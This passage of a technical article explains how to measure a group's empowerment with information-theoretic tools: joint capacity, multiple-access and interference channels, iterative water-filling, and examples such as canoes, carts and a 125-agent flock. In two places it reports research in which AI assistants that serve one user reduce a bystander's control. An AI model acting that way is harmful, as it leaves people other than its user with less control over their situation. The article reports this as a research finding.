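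d(a,b) = Σ p(r|a,b) log₂ [p(r|a,b) / q(r)], summed over the outcomes r.

If both steer left, the canoe is certain to enter a branch that has an average probability of ½, so the score is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Both steering right also scores 1 bit. If they disagree, the probabilities of the outcomes equal the average ones, so the score is 0. Finally, the algorithm multiplies each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score and rescales the results to add up to 1. The two agreeing actions go from 0.25 to 0.5 and the two disagreeing ones stay at 0.25, for a total of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 gives ⅓ for each agreeing action and ⅙ for each disagreeing one.

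The average outcome remains ½ for each branch, so the scores never change, and every pass doubles the weight of agreement relative to disagreement:

| Passes | Probability of each agreeing action | Probability of each disagreeing action | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.444 | 0.056 | 0.889 |
| 6 | 0.492 | 0.008 | 0.985 |
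| 10 | 0.4995 | 0.0005 | 0.999 |

The joint capacity is 1 bit, which the pair reaches by either both steering left or both steering right. If one person always steers left, the other has a capacity of only 0.32 bits. The two individual capacities add up to 0.64 bits, so the pair is superadditive under this fixed baseline.

The scores also show when to stop, because they bound the capacity. Their weighted average is the information from the current distribution, which is a lower bound, and the largest score is an upper bound. Before the first pass, these bounds are 0.5 and 1 bit. *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm* (Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis, 2024) explains that at the optimum, every joint action in use has a score equal to the capacity, and no unused action has a higher score.

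In a deterministic world, one pass is enough to reach the joint capacity, which is log₂ 3 for the two people who could each add a weight to a scale. The starting distribution must give every joint action a positive probability, though. Each pass multiplies the current probabilities, so an action that starts at zero stays at zero and is in effect forbidden.

### The size of the table

The canoe has four joint actions. A group of ten members with four actions each has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, joint actions for a single step, and about 1.1 trillion joint action sequences for two steps. Listing each member's actions separately for one step takes only 40 rows.

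The work in each pass is proportional to the number of joint actions times the number of outcomes, so with a thousand outcomes the ten members need about a billion table entries. The number of passes is less of a problem. A standard bound, which Fasoulakis and colleagues rederive and improve, limits it to the logarithm of the number of joint actions, divided by the acceptable error. For the ten members and an error of 0.01 bits, that is 20/0.01, or 2,000 passes. An eleventh member would raise this limit by a tenth but make the table four times as large. Even for one agent, *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the algorithm as too computationally demanding for a robot to run while operating.

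Estimating a group's empowerment from a random sample of its joint actions is risky, because the actions that matter may be rare. Suppose a vault opens only if ten people all turn their keys. The group has 1 bit of empowerment, but only one of its 1,024 joint actions opens the vault. A random sample of 100 would probably miss that action, and the group would appear to have no influence.

Some problems have a structure that makes the full joint table unnecessary. If ten people can each add an identical weight to a scale, only the total matters, so the table needs eleven rows instead of 1,024. For the people pushing a cart, a formula gave the joint capacity directly. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* handles 125 agents with a computation that grows with the square of their number, while a joint table would have 2¹²⁵ rows even if each agent had only two actions.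 That method gives each agent its own channel and no shared plan. But much of the saving comes from approximating the world as linear with Gaussian noise, and joint capacity would also take far less computation under that approximation.

### What a shared plan requires

Joint capacity rests on the assumption that one chooser, or one common source, determines the whole combination of actions. In Capdepuy and colleagues' model, this source is a variable that influences both agents and can produce any correlation between their actions. At the extreme, it is a list of instructions that specifies each member's action. The instructions must also reach all the members instantly and without using any resources, and the members must agree to carry them out.

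The fourth assumption is that the group observes the outcome as a whole. If ten people each control one lamp and see only that lamp, the group's 10 bits are available only to someone who can combine the ten observations.

Real groups often fail to act as one agent. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) argues that more capable AI agents do not necessarily form a more capable group. It draws on research showing that groups can fail to retrieve decisive information that their members hold between them.

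Members who pursue their own empowerment may not build a shared plan. Belikov describes two agents that take turns sending messages. If one picks a message at random from eight and the other always gives a matching reply, the sender has 3 bits of influence over what it observes next, although the exchange accomplishes nothing. Belikov compares this with the evolution of complex organisms, which required cells to stick together, specialize and limit conflict as well as communicate.

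### Who holds the control

If the canoe is replaced by a boat that A steers with a rudder while B is a passenger, the pair can still reach either branch, so its joint capacity is still 1 bit. But A now has 1 bit individually and B has 0, whereas each had 0.32 bits in the canoe. If B took the rudder from A, the joint capacity would still be 1 bit. Joint capacity is the same whether one member holds all the control or everyone shares it.

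A defender can reply that joint capacity, like national income, measures the whole, and that nobody expects a total to show how it is distributed. This is a good answer when the parts have no interests of their own, since it doesn't matter which hand a person steers with, but a weak one when the parts are people. Pointing out that empowerment measures capacity and not will doesn't help either, because B lacks the capacity to steer the boat, however much B wants to.

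Increasing one person's empowerment often reduces another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained AI assistants in small grid worlds to increase one user's empowerment and compared their effect on a bystander with that of a reference assistant. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. A single joint figure for the user and the bystander could stay level or rise despite the bystander's loss.

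The objection therefore holds wherever the distribution of control matters, and answering it requires more than one number. An analyst could compute the capacity of every subgroup, with everyone else at a stated baseline. In the boat, A has 1 bit with or without B, and B alone has none, so A clearly holds the control. But ten members form 1,023 subgroups, and every figure except the whole group's still depends on what the analyst assumes the others do.

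### Outcomes the group would never choose

Suppose A wants to take the left branch, B wants to take the right, and neither will give way. They steer against each other, so the current determines which branch they take. Their joint capacity is still 1 bit, even though they will never choose a branch together.

Distinguishing what a group can do from what it is willing to do is more useful here. An operator who never touches a dial can still turn it. The same is true of a group with a working way of making decisions. For example, a parliament that could repeal a law by a simple vote has that power even if it never uses it.

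The reply fails if the group has no such procedure. The operator can turn the dial just by deciding to, but neither canoeist can produce an agreement that way. Their ability to steer right together depends on whether they can talk, bargain and trust each other's promises. Joint capacity leaves out these facts, though they are as much a part of the canoeists' situation as the current is.

In a simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues, five countries with 1,000 citizens in total vote on how much to pollute. A model that treats each country as one agent predicts how pollution responds when citizens' preferences change. The model's error is 89% lower than that of a forecast of no change if each country adopts the median vote, and 95% lower if voters are charged for the costs their votes impose on others. If a randomly chosen citizen dictates the level, the model does 9% worse than that forecast.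 Citizens who all asked for the same level would get it under any of the three rules, so their joint capacity over the level of pollution is the same in all three cases, although only two of the rules make a country behave like a single agent.

An analyst can build the obstacles into the calculation, either by giving a starting probability of zero to joint actions that the members could not agree on or by treating the bargaining as a series of actions. Both methods require the analyst to judge which disagreements are fixed and which the members could overcome. If the canoeists are willing to cooperate but have no means of coordinating, every joint action is still possible, but the pair's capacity is only the 0.5 bits available through independent action, half its joint capacity.

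## The group as members who act without a shared plan

On a second view, a group's empowerment includes only what its members can do when each acts independently of the others. This is its independent-action capacity, which for the canoe is half the joint capacity. Joint capacity is the same for a crowd of strangers as for a trained crew with the same tools, even though the strangers have no signal for choosing a joint action.

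### The capacity region

The multiple-access channel comes from communications engineering. Leditzky, Alhejji and colleagues (2020), in *Playing Games with Multiple Access Channels*, give the example of two mobile phones sending data to one tower. Suppose A and B each write a message into the world through their actions, over many repetitions, and one reader who sees only the outcomes has to recover both messages. Let u be the number of bits per action that A conveys and v the number that B conveys. In the early 1970s, Ahlswede and Liao proved that the two can reach any pair of rates that satisfies

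u ≤ I(A; R | B)

v ≤ I(B; R | A)

u + v ≤ I(A,B; R)

for some independent policies p(a) and p(b). The capacity region consists of all these pairs, plus those that A and B can reach by switching between policies on a fixed schedule. The largest total u + v in the region is the independent-action capacity.

The limits on u and v are the members' known-action figures, and the limit on u + v is the joint information. The known-action figures of independent members usually add up to more than the joint information. When they do, the members can't both reach their maximum at once, and the region shows how much influence one must lose for the other to gain more.

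In the scale example, A and B each add a one-kilogram weight half the time. Each could convey 1 bit to a reader who knew the other's action, but together they can convey only 1.5 bits. If A conveys 1 bit, B can convey half a bit, because a reading of 0 or 2 reveals B's action and a reading of 1 doesn't. The reader can work out B's message first, then subtract B's weights from the readings to recover A's. B's first half bit therefore doesn't reduce A's rate, but anything more that B conveys reduces it by the same amount, until B conveys 1 bit and A conveys half a bit. At either extreme, the 1-bit rate is what a member can convey when the reader knows the other's action, and the half-bit rate is what a member can convey when the reader treats the other's action as noise.

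With the staircase light, the total is 1 bit and either person could convey all of it, so the exchange is always one for one. With separate lamps there is no trade-off, since each person can convey 1 bit whatever the other does. The region also distinguishes the canoe, where either person can convey something, from the boat in which A holds the rudder and B can convey nothing. Joint capacity could not distinguish these two cases.

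With more members, the region has one inequality for every subgroup. If these inequalities allow the members' actions to depend on each other in any way, they describe the region for members and a reader who share "non-signalling" correlations, as Yao and Jafar (2026) proved in *The Capacity Region of the Multiple Access Channel with Non-Signaling Assistance*. Such correlations cannot carry a message by themselves, and they include everything that quantum entanglement can produce. They raise the total for the scale from 1.5 bits to 1.585, its joint capacity.

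### One step in a shared world

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv introduced this channel to the study of empowerment in their 2012 paper *Perception-action loops of multiple agents*. The paper calls the environment a "choke point" because the agents' influence has to pass through it to reach any sensor. The model includes only what is needed to study this effect.

The model covers a single step, so neither agent can react to the other. Extending it to several steps would require directed information. The environment always starts in the same state, and what follows depends only on the two actions, so differences in what the agents know about the starting conditions don't matter. Both agents see the whole resulting state. A variable C represents everything the agents share from the past, which can correlate their actions. Without C, the model is exactly the multiple-access channel.

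These assumptions isolate the effect of coordination, but they exclude much of what happens in ordinary groups, where members may see only part of the world, change it in lasting ways and have to send signals through the same environment they act on. Capdepuy and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results hold in such cases or for more than two agents.

### Three classes of channel

The paper classifies channels by how coordination affects them. It compares the two capacities and also uses a stricter capacity region, in which the reader knows C but not the other agent's action. If the agents share no information, each agent's limit is its noise figure.

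In a non-interfering channel, each agent controls a separate aspect of the outcome. Two people who each control one lamp have 2 bits of joint empowerment whether or not they share a signal to coordinate, because making their actions depend on each other could only lower the total.

In a weakly interfering channel, the two capacities are still equal, but a shared signal lets the agents divide influence in ways they otherwise could not. The paper's example is the XOR rule of the staircase light, which has a capacity of 1 bit with or without the signal. Each person's switching hides the other's. If the two want equal shares and have no signal, they do best by leaving their switches in one position about seven times in eight, which gives each of them about 0.21 bits. If they use a signal to take turns, one can hold still while the other acts, and each gets 0.5 bits on average.

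In a strongly interfering channel, joint capacity exceeds independent-action capacity. The paper's example is the canoe. The scale is also a strongly interfering channel, although coordination increases its capacity by only 0.085 bits.

### Two agents in a corridor

Capdepuy and colleagues then apply these classes to the narrow corridor in which two agents cannot share a tile. Both move at the same moment. An agent that walks into its partner stays where it is, unless the partner is moving out of the way. If both head for the same empty tile, chance decides which of them gets it. In one version the agents can only step left or right, and in the other they can also stay put. The capacities in bits are:

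| Starting position | Left or right only, both capacities | With "stay", independent-action capacity | With "stay", joint capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching | 2 | 2.5 | 2.58 |
| One tile apart | 2 | 2.92 | 3 |
| Two tiles apart | 2 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

Agents that can only step left or right are non-interfering at every distance, even when they collide. If they are touching, with A on the left, they can both shift left, both shift right, move apart, or walk into each other and stay where they are. Each pair of moves produces a different arrangement, so an observer can always tell which pair was made. A also keeps its influence whatever B does, because it ends up one tile to the left of where it began if and only if it steps left. If the agents start one tile apart and both step into the gap, the result is random, but no other pair of moves can produce either of the two possible results,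 so an observer can still identify the moves.

The extra action changes this, because an agent that stays put looks the same as one that walks into a partner who isn't moving. Touching agents that act independently do best if each steps away half the time, stays a quarter of the time and pushes a quarter of the time. Both then move apart a quarter of the time, nothing changes another quarter of the time, and each of the four other arrangements occurs an eighth of the time, which gives 2.5 bits. Coordinated agents can make all six arrangements equally likely.

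When the agents start one tile apart, both stepping into the gap causes a random collision. A coordinated pair avoids that combination and can reliably produce eight arrangements, or 3 bits. Independent agents can rule out a collision only if one of them never steps into the gap. When the agents start two tiles apart, they cannot meet in one step, so the channel is again non-interfering.

Coordination adds little empowerment here, at most about 0.08 bits. Distance matters much more, since two uncoordinated agents have 0.67 bits more when they start two tiles apart than when they start touching.

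### Policies chosen together

Independent-action capacity requires the members' actions to be independent of each other, but it is maximized over both policies together. The policies are therefore chosen as a pair, as a single planner would choose them.

With the two-key door, the pair gets its full 1 bit only if the door opens half the time. If both people follow the same policy, each must turn the key with a probability of √½, or about 0.707. If each turns it half the time, the pair has only 0.81 bits. The loss grows quickly with the size of the group. For the vault that needs ten keys, each person must turn with a probability of about 0.933 to reach 1 bit. If all ten turn half the time, the group has about 0.01 bits.

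Members who pursue their own empowerment would not find the right policies either. Suppose each person at the door keeps adjusting to the other to maximize their own empowerment under the noise baseline. They end up turning about 39% of the time, which gives each of them 0.24 bits and the pair 0.62 bits. Each would have 0.38 bits if both turned 71% of the time, but either could then gain by turning less often.

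The door example also has more than one optimal pair of policies. A can always turn while B turns half the time, or the reverse, and both arrangements give 1 bit. But if both always turn, the door is always open and the pair has no influence, so someone has to decide who takes which role.

Agreeing on policies is no problem in communications engineering, because the designers of the phones can settle them in advance. Leditzky and colleagues base their channels on games in which the players may likewise agree on a strategy beforehand but may not communicate once play begins. A defender of independent-action capacity can argue that many groups are in this position. Their members need to agree on policies only once, and custom or a manual can settle these for them, whereas joint capacity needs a fresh common signal for every action.

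This defence is fair, but it narrows the view, because independent-action capacity suits groups that have shared conventions and no live communication. Strangers without conventions have only the joint information that their actual policies produce, such as the 0.81 or 0.62 bits at the door. A convention is also hard to distinguish from a plan. A manual that specifies how often people should turn their keys could also contain a list of coin tosses for everyone to follow, which would correlate their actions. The definition excludes the list by stipulation, although Capdepuy and colleagues prove that the list would add nothing for a reader who also had a copy.

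### Why the maximum is hard to find

Independent-action capacity lacks the convexity that makes joint capacity easy to search for, because a mixture of independent policies is usually not independent. *Action-Graph Policies*, a 2026 paper on teams of learning agents, has an example in which exactly one agent should act. In a group of ten, "only the third agent acts" is an independent policy, and so is the corresponding rule for each of the other agents. If the group draws lots to choose one of these rules, exactly one agent always acts, but the agents' actions now depend on each other. If each agent instead acts independently with a 10% chance, exactly one acts only 39% of the time.

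Calvo, Palomar and colleagues (2010) trace the whole difficulty to this restriction in *On the Computation of the Capacity Region of the Discrete MAC*. Suppose a table lists the probability of every joint action, with a row for each of A's actions and a column for each of B's. If A and B act independently, the rows are all multiples of one another, so the table has rank one. Without this rank-one condition, the problem would be convex. One method is to improve A's policy while holding B's fixed, then do the reverse, and keep alternating. Each step is easy, but Calvo and colleagues report that the method gives unacceptable results in simulations. At the two-key door, for example, it makes no progress if both people start by never turning their keys, since neither can change the outcome alone.

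Rezaeian and Grant (2004) generalized the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to independent senders in *Computation of total capacity for discrete memoryless multiple-access channels*, and Capdepuy and colleagues used their method. The method builds on a condition that the best policies must satisfy. A single sender's policy is optimal if all the actions it uses have equal scores and no other action scores higher. For independent senders, the corresponding condition uses the score of each of A's actions averaged over B's policy, and the score of each of B's actions averaged over A's policy.

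Bühler and Wunder (2009), in *On Capacity Computation for the Two-User Binary Multiple-Access Channel*, showed that policies can meet the averaged condition without being optimal. Their counterexample has two members with two actions each and two possible outcomes. One of the outcomes has these probabilities:

| | B's first action | B's second action |
|---|---|---|
| A's first action | 2/3 | 1/4 |
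| A's second action | 1/1000 | 5/8 |

Three pairs of policies satisfy the condition. The best gives 0.46 bits, with B always taking the first action while A varies. Another gives only 0.42 bits, with A always taking the second action while B varies, but no small change to the policies improves it. The third is a saddle point, from which some changes raise the figure and others lower it. Bühler and Wunder conclude that the earlier work, including Rezaeian and Grant's, is partly incorrect, so the algorithm's answer may fall short of the true capacity. This is not a serious problem for the corridor, where each agent has at most three actions and an exhaustive search can check the results. For touching agents, simple algebra confirms the 2.5 bits.

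Better algorithms can't remove the difficulty entirely. Leditzky and colleagues proved that computing independent-action capacity exactly is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof starts from a logical formula with n true-or-false variables and m clauses, each involving three of the variables. A names a clause and gives values for its three variables, and B names one variable and gives its value. If A's values satisfy the clause and agree with B's value whenever B's variable is in that clause, the outcome is the clause and variable they named. Otherwise, the outcome is a random clause and variable.

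If some assignment of values satisfies the whole formula, both members can always answer from it. They then convey everything they name, which is log₂ m + log₂ n bits. If no assignment does, they sometimes fail, and the capacity is lower. It is NP-hard to decide whether the capacity equals this maximum or falls short of it by an amount of order 1/n³. For joint capacity, by contrast, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm reaches the same precision in a number of passes that grows only slightly faster than n³.

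The theorem concerns the worst case and a precision that becomes finer as the problem grows, so it does not rule out useful approximations. Calvo and colleagues use joint capacity as an upper bound on the answer. For a lower bound, they have the members act independently, each using its actions as often as in the best coordinated plan. In the canoe, that plan has each person steering left half the time, and doing so independently gives 0.5 bits, which is the exact answer. The upper bound is less dependable, since it can be arbitrarily loose for channels constructed in *On the separation of correlation-assisted sum capacities of multiple access channels* (Seshadri, Leditzky and colleagues, 2023). The paper also gives an algorithm that computes the capacity for any two members to a fixed precision, in a time that grows somewhat faster than any power of the problem's size. The algorithm is efficient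 for a large family of channels in which one member has only two actions.

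## Members with separate channels that interfere with one another

On a third view of group empowerment, each agent tries to control its own future through its own channel, the other agents interfere with it, and the group as a whole has no channel. The agents are like Wi-Fi routers in two adjoining flats. Each router sends data to its own household, whose devices receive the other router's signal only as interference, and nobody needs a record of what both routers sent.

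Engineers call this arrangement an interference channel. Each sender has its own receiver, and the receivers share no information (Leshem and Zehavi, 2009, *Game theory and the frequency selective interference channel*), whereas all senders in a multiple-access channel share one receiver. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* applies this model to empowerment, treating each agent's actions as the signal and that agent's future state as the receiver.

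The two people at the two-key door were playing this kind of game when they kept adjusting to each other to raise their own empowerment, though both watched the same door. The 2026 paper extends the game to agents that move continuously and each sense something different.

### Own effects and cross effects

The calculation first predicts the path that the whole system would follow if no agent did anything. It then works out how far a small push by each agent, at each moment up to the horizon, would shift each agent's future reading. For small enough pushes, doubling the push doubles the shift, so a table of numbers can describe all the effects. This step is called linearization, and the table is the sensitivity matrix. With two agents, A's part of the matrix gives

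s = F a + G b + noise,

where a and b list the two agents' pushes and s is the shift in what A senses. The own-effect block F contains the effects of A's pushes on A's future, and the cross-effect block G contains the effects of B's. B has a similar equation with its own two blocks. A flock of 125 agents has 125 own-effect blocks and 15,500 cross-effect blocks.

The approximation is reliable only near the predicted path, so it would not be reliable for a push hard enough to swing a pendulum over the top. Like the people pushing the cart, each agent has a power budget. Without one, an agent could overcome any noise by pushing harder, and its capacity would be infinite.

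A treats everything that arrives through G as noise, so this is the noise baseline. Let Q be the covariance matrix of A's pushes, which records how much power A puts into each push and how far the pushes vary together. Let V be the same for B, and Z for the background noise. The total disturbance at A's sensor is then

K = Z + G V Gᵀ,

and A's empowerment is

E = max ½ log₂ det(I + K⁻¹ F Q Fᵀ), over all Q within A's power budget.

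The determinant (det) turns a matrix into a single number. Here it replaces the 1 + x from the example of one person pushing a cart. Each additional agent adds a term like G V Gᵀ to the disturbance.

### Water-filling

The formula becomes simpler once the calculation separates A's pushes into independent directions, which are patterns of pushing whose effects A can tell apart. Each direction has a floor f, the power of the disturbance in that direction relative to the strength of A's effect there. If A puts power p into each direction, its information is

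Σ ½ log₂(1 + p/f), summed over the directions.

The best division of the power budget matches how water settles in a tank with an uneven bottom. The tank has one section per direction, each with its bottom at height f, and the budget is the total amount of water. The water settles at a single level L, so each section holds an amount p = L − f, or nothing if its bottom is above the water. This division is best because a little extra power in a direction adds information in proportion to 1/(f + p), and f + p equals L in every section that holds water. Moving power from one section to another would therefore gain nothing.

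Suppose A has a budget of 4 and two directions with floors of 1 and 3. The water settles at level 4, so A puts 3 units into the first direction and 1 into the second, which gives 1.21 bits. An even split would give 1.16 bits. With a budget of 1, the water would not reach the second direction's floor, and A would put everything into the first direction.

When a second agent, B, pushes in a direction that affects A, A's floor rises in that direction and A moves power to other directions. This changes B's floors, so B divides its power again, and then A does the same. Iterative water-filling repeats these steps until neither agent's division changes. The agents have then reached a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

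*The MIMO Iterative Waterfilling Algorithm* (Scutari, Palomar and Barbarossa, 2008) studies the same game among radio links with several antennas. The game always has at least one equilibrium, and the links can look for one without a central controller. Each link needs to know only its own channel and the total disturbance at its own receiver, not where that disturbance comes from.

### Two carts joined by a cord

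A case with one direction per agent needs no matrices. Two people each push their own cart along a track, and an elastic cord joins the carts. Each person watches only their own cart. Let x again be the power of a push relative to the noise, and let h be the share of a push's power that reaches the other cart. Each person's empowerment is

½ log₂(1 + x/(1 + hx)).

There is nothing to divide between directions, and pushing harder never reduces a person's own figure, so both use their whole budget whatever the other does. Leshem and Zehavi (2007), in *Cooperative game theory and the Gaussian interference channel*, derive the same result for any number of radio users who share a uniform band. With x = 15, a person whose partner stands still has 2 bits. When both push, the figures in bits are:

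| Share of power that crosses (h) | Each person's empowerment | Sum of the two | Independent-action capacity for a reader who sees both carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.91 | 3.81 | 3.99 |
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 2.81 | 3.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.47 | 3.34 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 2.97 |

The last column treats the same carts as a multiple-access channel with one reader, who sees both carts. At h = 0.5, that reader could recover 3.34 bits about the two people's pushes, more than twice the sum of their separate figures. The cord carries B's push to A's cart, but the push also moves B's cart, so the reader can correct for it when inferring A's push.

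The sum can never exceed the independent-action capacity in this model. Observing both carts gives at least as much information about A's pushes as observing A's cart alone, and the same is true for B. When people act independently, the noise sum for both carts never exceeds the joint information. The midway result doesn't apply here because it requires everyone's figure to refer to the same outcome.

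Extra strength helps much less when everyone has it. Each person's added power also disturbs the other more, so neither person's empowerment can exceed ½ log₂(1 + 1/h), or 0.79 bits at h = 0.5, however hard both push. If only A gets stronger and can push twice as hard as B, which means four times the power, A's empowerment rises from 0.73 to 1.51 bits and B's falls from 0.73 to 0.28.

### Two rafts and a dilemma

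The agents have a real choice when each can act in two directions. Suppose each person pushes a raft instead of a cart. The rafts can move along a river or across it, and half the power of each push reaches the other raft in the same direction. Each person can use up to 15 units of power, against noise of 1 unit.

If A pushes only along the river and B only across it, they don't interfere and each has 2 bits. But A can do better by dividing its power between the two directions by water-filling. The noise plus interference A faces is 1 along the river and 8.5 across it, since half of B's 15 units arrive there. The water level is therefore 12.25, and A puts a quarter of its power across the river. This raises A to 2.07 bits and lowers B to 1.32. B then puts three-eighths of its power along the river, and A adjusts again. Each adjustment leaves the agent making it half as far from an even split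 as the other agent. When both have reached an even split, each has 1.37 bits.

Both people are now worse off than when each kept to one direction, yet neither can gain by going back alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Leshem and Zehavi analyze for two radio users with two frequency bands. It arises only when more than a fifth of the power crosses between the rafts. An agreement to divide the directions would then help both people, but iterative water-filling provides no way to reach one. When less than a fifth crosses, competing gives both people more than dividing the directions would. At h = 0.01, for instance, each gets almost 3 bits by using both directions.

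The procedure may also fail to settle. *Convergence of Iterative Water-Filling in Multi-User Non-Cooperative Power Control* (Wang, 2025) gives conditions under which the agents reach a unique equilibrium from any starting point. All of these conditions require the cross effects to be small compared with the own effects. When cross effects are large, the agents may cycle forever. Leshem and Zehavi describe three radio users in a triangle, where each user's interference at the next user's receiver has twice the power of that user's own signal. In the only equilibrium, each user puts two-thirds of their power into the quieter band, but users who keep responding to each other jump from band to band and never reach it. Moving only part of the way towards the best response at each step can sometimes stop the cycling.

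### Two pendulums joined by a tendon

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* first tests the method on two pendulums whose tips are joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent can twist only its own hinge and senses only its own angle. Each agent's horizon is 1.3 seconds, in steps of 0.01 seconds. An "egoistic" agent moves towards states that increase its own empowerment, and an "altruistic" agent moves towards states that increase its partner's.

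An agent that wants more influence over its pendulum's angle has good reason to stand the pendulum up. Gravity pulls a hanging pendulum back towards the bottom, so the effect of a small push soon fades. Near the top, gravity amplifies the effect, so slight pushes in opposite directions lead to very different angles a second later.

The paper varies each agent's maximum torque (twisting force) and records which pendulums end within one radian, or about 57 degrees, of upright. When two egoistic agents differ greatly in strength, the stronger one usually stands up and stays up, while the tendon holds the weaker one back. Agents of similar strength can both stand up, and each then has high empowerment, though generally less than a dominant agent has when the strengths are very unequal. The carts follow the same pattern, with 0.73 bits of empowerment for each of two equally strong people and 1.51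 bits for the stronger of two unequal people. An egoistic agent with a maximum torque below about 0.5 in the simulation's units never gets upright.

If the right-hand agent is altruistic and the left-hand agent remains egoistic, the left pendulum stands up over a much wider range of torques than when both agents are egoistic. The left agent needs less torque to stand up when the right agent is stronger. The tendon and the motors are the same in both experiments, so the right agent's aim alone determines whether its strength keeps the left pendulum down or helps it stand up.

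This result suggests that the cross effects are not purely a disturbance. The formula still treats the altruist's pushes as noise in the left agent's empowerment, but the altruist helps by moving the pair to a state where the left agent's own pushes have more effect. The method can therefore find assistance that improves an agent's position, but it does not count assistance that consists of acting together at the time.

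### A flock of 125

The second test uses a model of flocking that the physicist Tamás Vicsek and colleagues introduced in 1995. Each agent moves at constant speed and turns towards the average heading of its neighbours. In the 2026 paper's version, each of the 125 agents can also steer by controlling how quickly its turning speeds up or slows down, and senses only its own heading.

Under the original rule, the flock gradually lines up in one direction and its members' average empowerment falls steadily. An agent in an aligned flock has little control over its heading, because its neighbours keep pulling it back to theirs. When each agent acts to raise its own empowerment, the average stays much higher. These agents start with random headings, gather into thin strands and, by 200 seconds, form a band with two streams moving in opposite directions.

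Physicists measure alignment with an order parameter, the length of the average heading vector. It is 1 if all agents move the same way and 0 if their headings cancel out. The original flock approaches 1. The egoistic flock stays near 0 because it forms two orderly streams that cancel each other, although a value near 0 usually suggests disorder. The agents produce this pattern without aiming for it, planning it or exchanging messages.

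The experiment compares selfish steering only with no steering, because the agents in the aligned flock never use their steering. It shows that selfish steering preserves more individual control, but a flock that steered to raise its total empowerment might do better still, as the people on the rafts could by dividing the directions between them.

In another run, all 100 agents act to increase the empowerment of one of them, the leader. The leader's empowerment rises. The other 99 line up with one another, and the leader moves in the opposite direction. They give up some of their own freedom to choose a direction so that the leader has more. Similarly, AI assistants that serve one user can leave bystanders with less control.

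The flock also shows why the method can handle large groups. Agents affect one another mainly at close range. In the paper's measurements, about a tenth of all pairs were within 1.76 units of each other. Between 1.76 and 3.52 units, the average cross effect was about 700 times weaker. An agent's water-filling can therefore leave out nearly all agents except its neighbours, and adding distant agents makes almost no difference to the calculation.

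### Individual figures without a group figure

For a flock of 125 birds, the method produces 125 individual values but no value for the flock as a whole. A supporter of this approach could reply that no group value is missing, because the earlier group measures require an observer who sees the whole outcome, and no bird, driver or router does. If each member can perceive only its own future, the individual values describe all the control that anyone in the group can use. They also show who has that control, whereas joint capacity was the same whichever person in the boat had the rudder.

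The reply works well for a flock or for neighbouring Wi-Fi networks, whose members have no common task. It works less well for a crew, because judging whether a crew has gained or lost control requires a way to combine the members' numbers, and the method doesn't include one. The obvious candidate, their sum, depends on which equilibrium the members reach. Suppose two people both watch the staircase light. If A switches at random and B does nothing, A has 1 bit and B has zero. B can't gain by joining in, because A's random switching already hides anything B does, so this is an equilibrium with a total of 1 bit. If both switch at random, each has zero and neither can improve on that alone, so this is also an equilibrium, with a total of zero. The wiring and the pair's joint capacity of 1 bit are the same in both cases.

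Part of the noise that each agent faces is also an artifact of the calculation, which assumes that the other agents make the pushes that would best reveal their influence, as varied as their budgets allow, rather than the pushes they will actually make. In the flock, an agent's neighbours settle into a stream and become fairly predictable, but the calculation treats them as if they were steering at random. An agent that could predict its neighbours would therefore have more control than its calculated empowerment indicates.

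### Other agents as more than noise

How much the noise assumption lowers the total depends on the strength of the cross effects. For two senders with Gaussian noise, *Sum Capacity of the Gaussian Interference Channel in the Low Interference Regime* (2008) proves that treating interference as noise gives the highest possible total when the interference is below certain thresholds. Most pairs in the flock affect each other so weakly that the assumption probably lowers the total only slightly.

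At the other extreme, when interference is very strong, treating it as noise can remove almost all of each person's empowerment. Suppose the cords joining the two carts are replaced by a mechanism that makes each push move the other person's cart four times as far as the pusher's own. With the same budgets as before, treating the other's pushes as noise leaves each person with 0.04 bits. But B's pushes now show so clearly in the movement of A's cart that A could work out what B did, subtract it and recover the full 2 bits. Leshem and Zehavi call it surprising that very strong interference does not reduce capacity at all. The method requires each receiver to know the other sender's code, which is reasonable for radios that follow a common standard but less so for strangers.

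Between these extremes, a receiver may do best to decode part of the other's signal and treat the rest as noise. Leshem and Zehavi (2009) described the capacity region of the interference channel as an open problem, even for two users. *The Gaussian Multiuser Channel Capacity Region* (Cioffi, 2026) gives a region for all linear Gaussian channels, under a definition of "memoryless" that restricts how signals may depend on one another over time. Each sender divides its message into parts, and each part has its own set of receivers that must decode it. Three users have 12 possible parts in total. For 125 users the number exceeds 10³⁹, so a flock would have to rule out nearly all of them before it could use the scheme.

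Agents can also gain from others by sensing them. In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv placed two agents on an 8 by 8 grid, where a move failed if it would make their bodies overlap. Each agent sensed its own position and between none and all of the other's, with some noise. When the agents could collide, they had more empowerment the more they sensed of each other. An agent that senses its partner can influence what it senses by getting in the partner's way. Larger bodies also raised empowerment up to a point, but in further trials it fell when the agents were so large that they blocked each other most of the time.

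Empty surroundings make this effect stronger. Salge and colleagues describe later simulations in which agents sense only how many others are in each direction. Agents evolved to maximize their own empowerment form lasting structures, which give them something to sense in an otherwise featureless world. But whether selfish agents end up with high empowerment overall depends heavily on the situation.

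*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) rewards agents for affecting what others do. Each learning agent compares another agent's likely next action with what that action would have been if the learning agent had acted differently, and receives a larger reward for a larger change. On average, this reward equals the mutual information between the agents' actions, which measures coordination in a group. The interference-channel model assumes this mutual information is zero.

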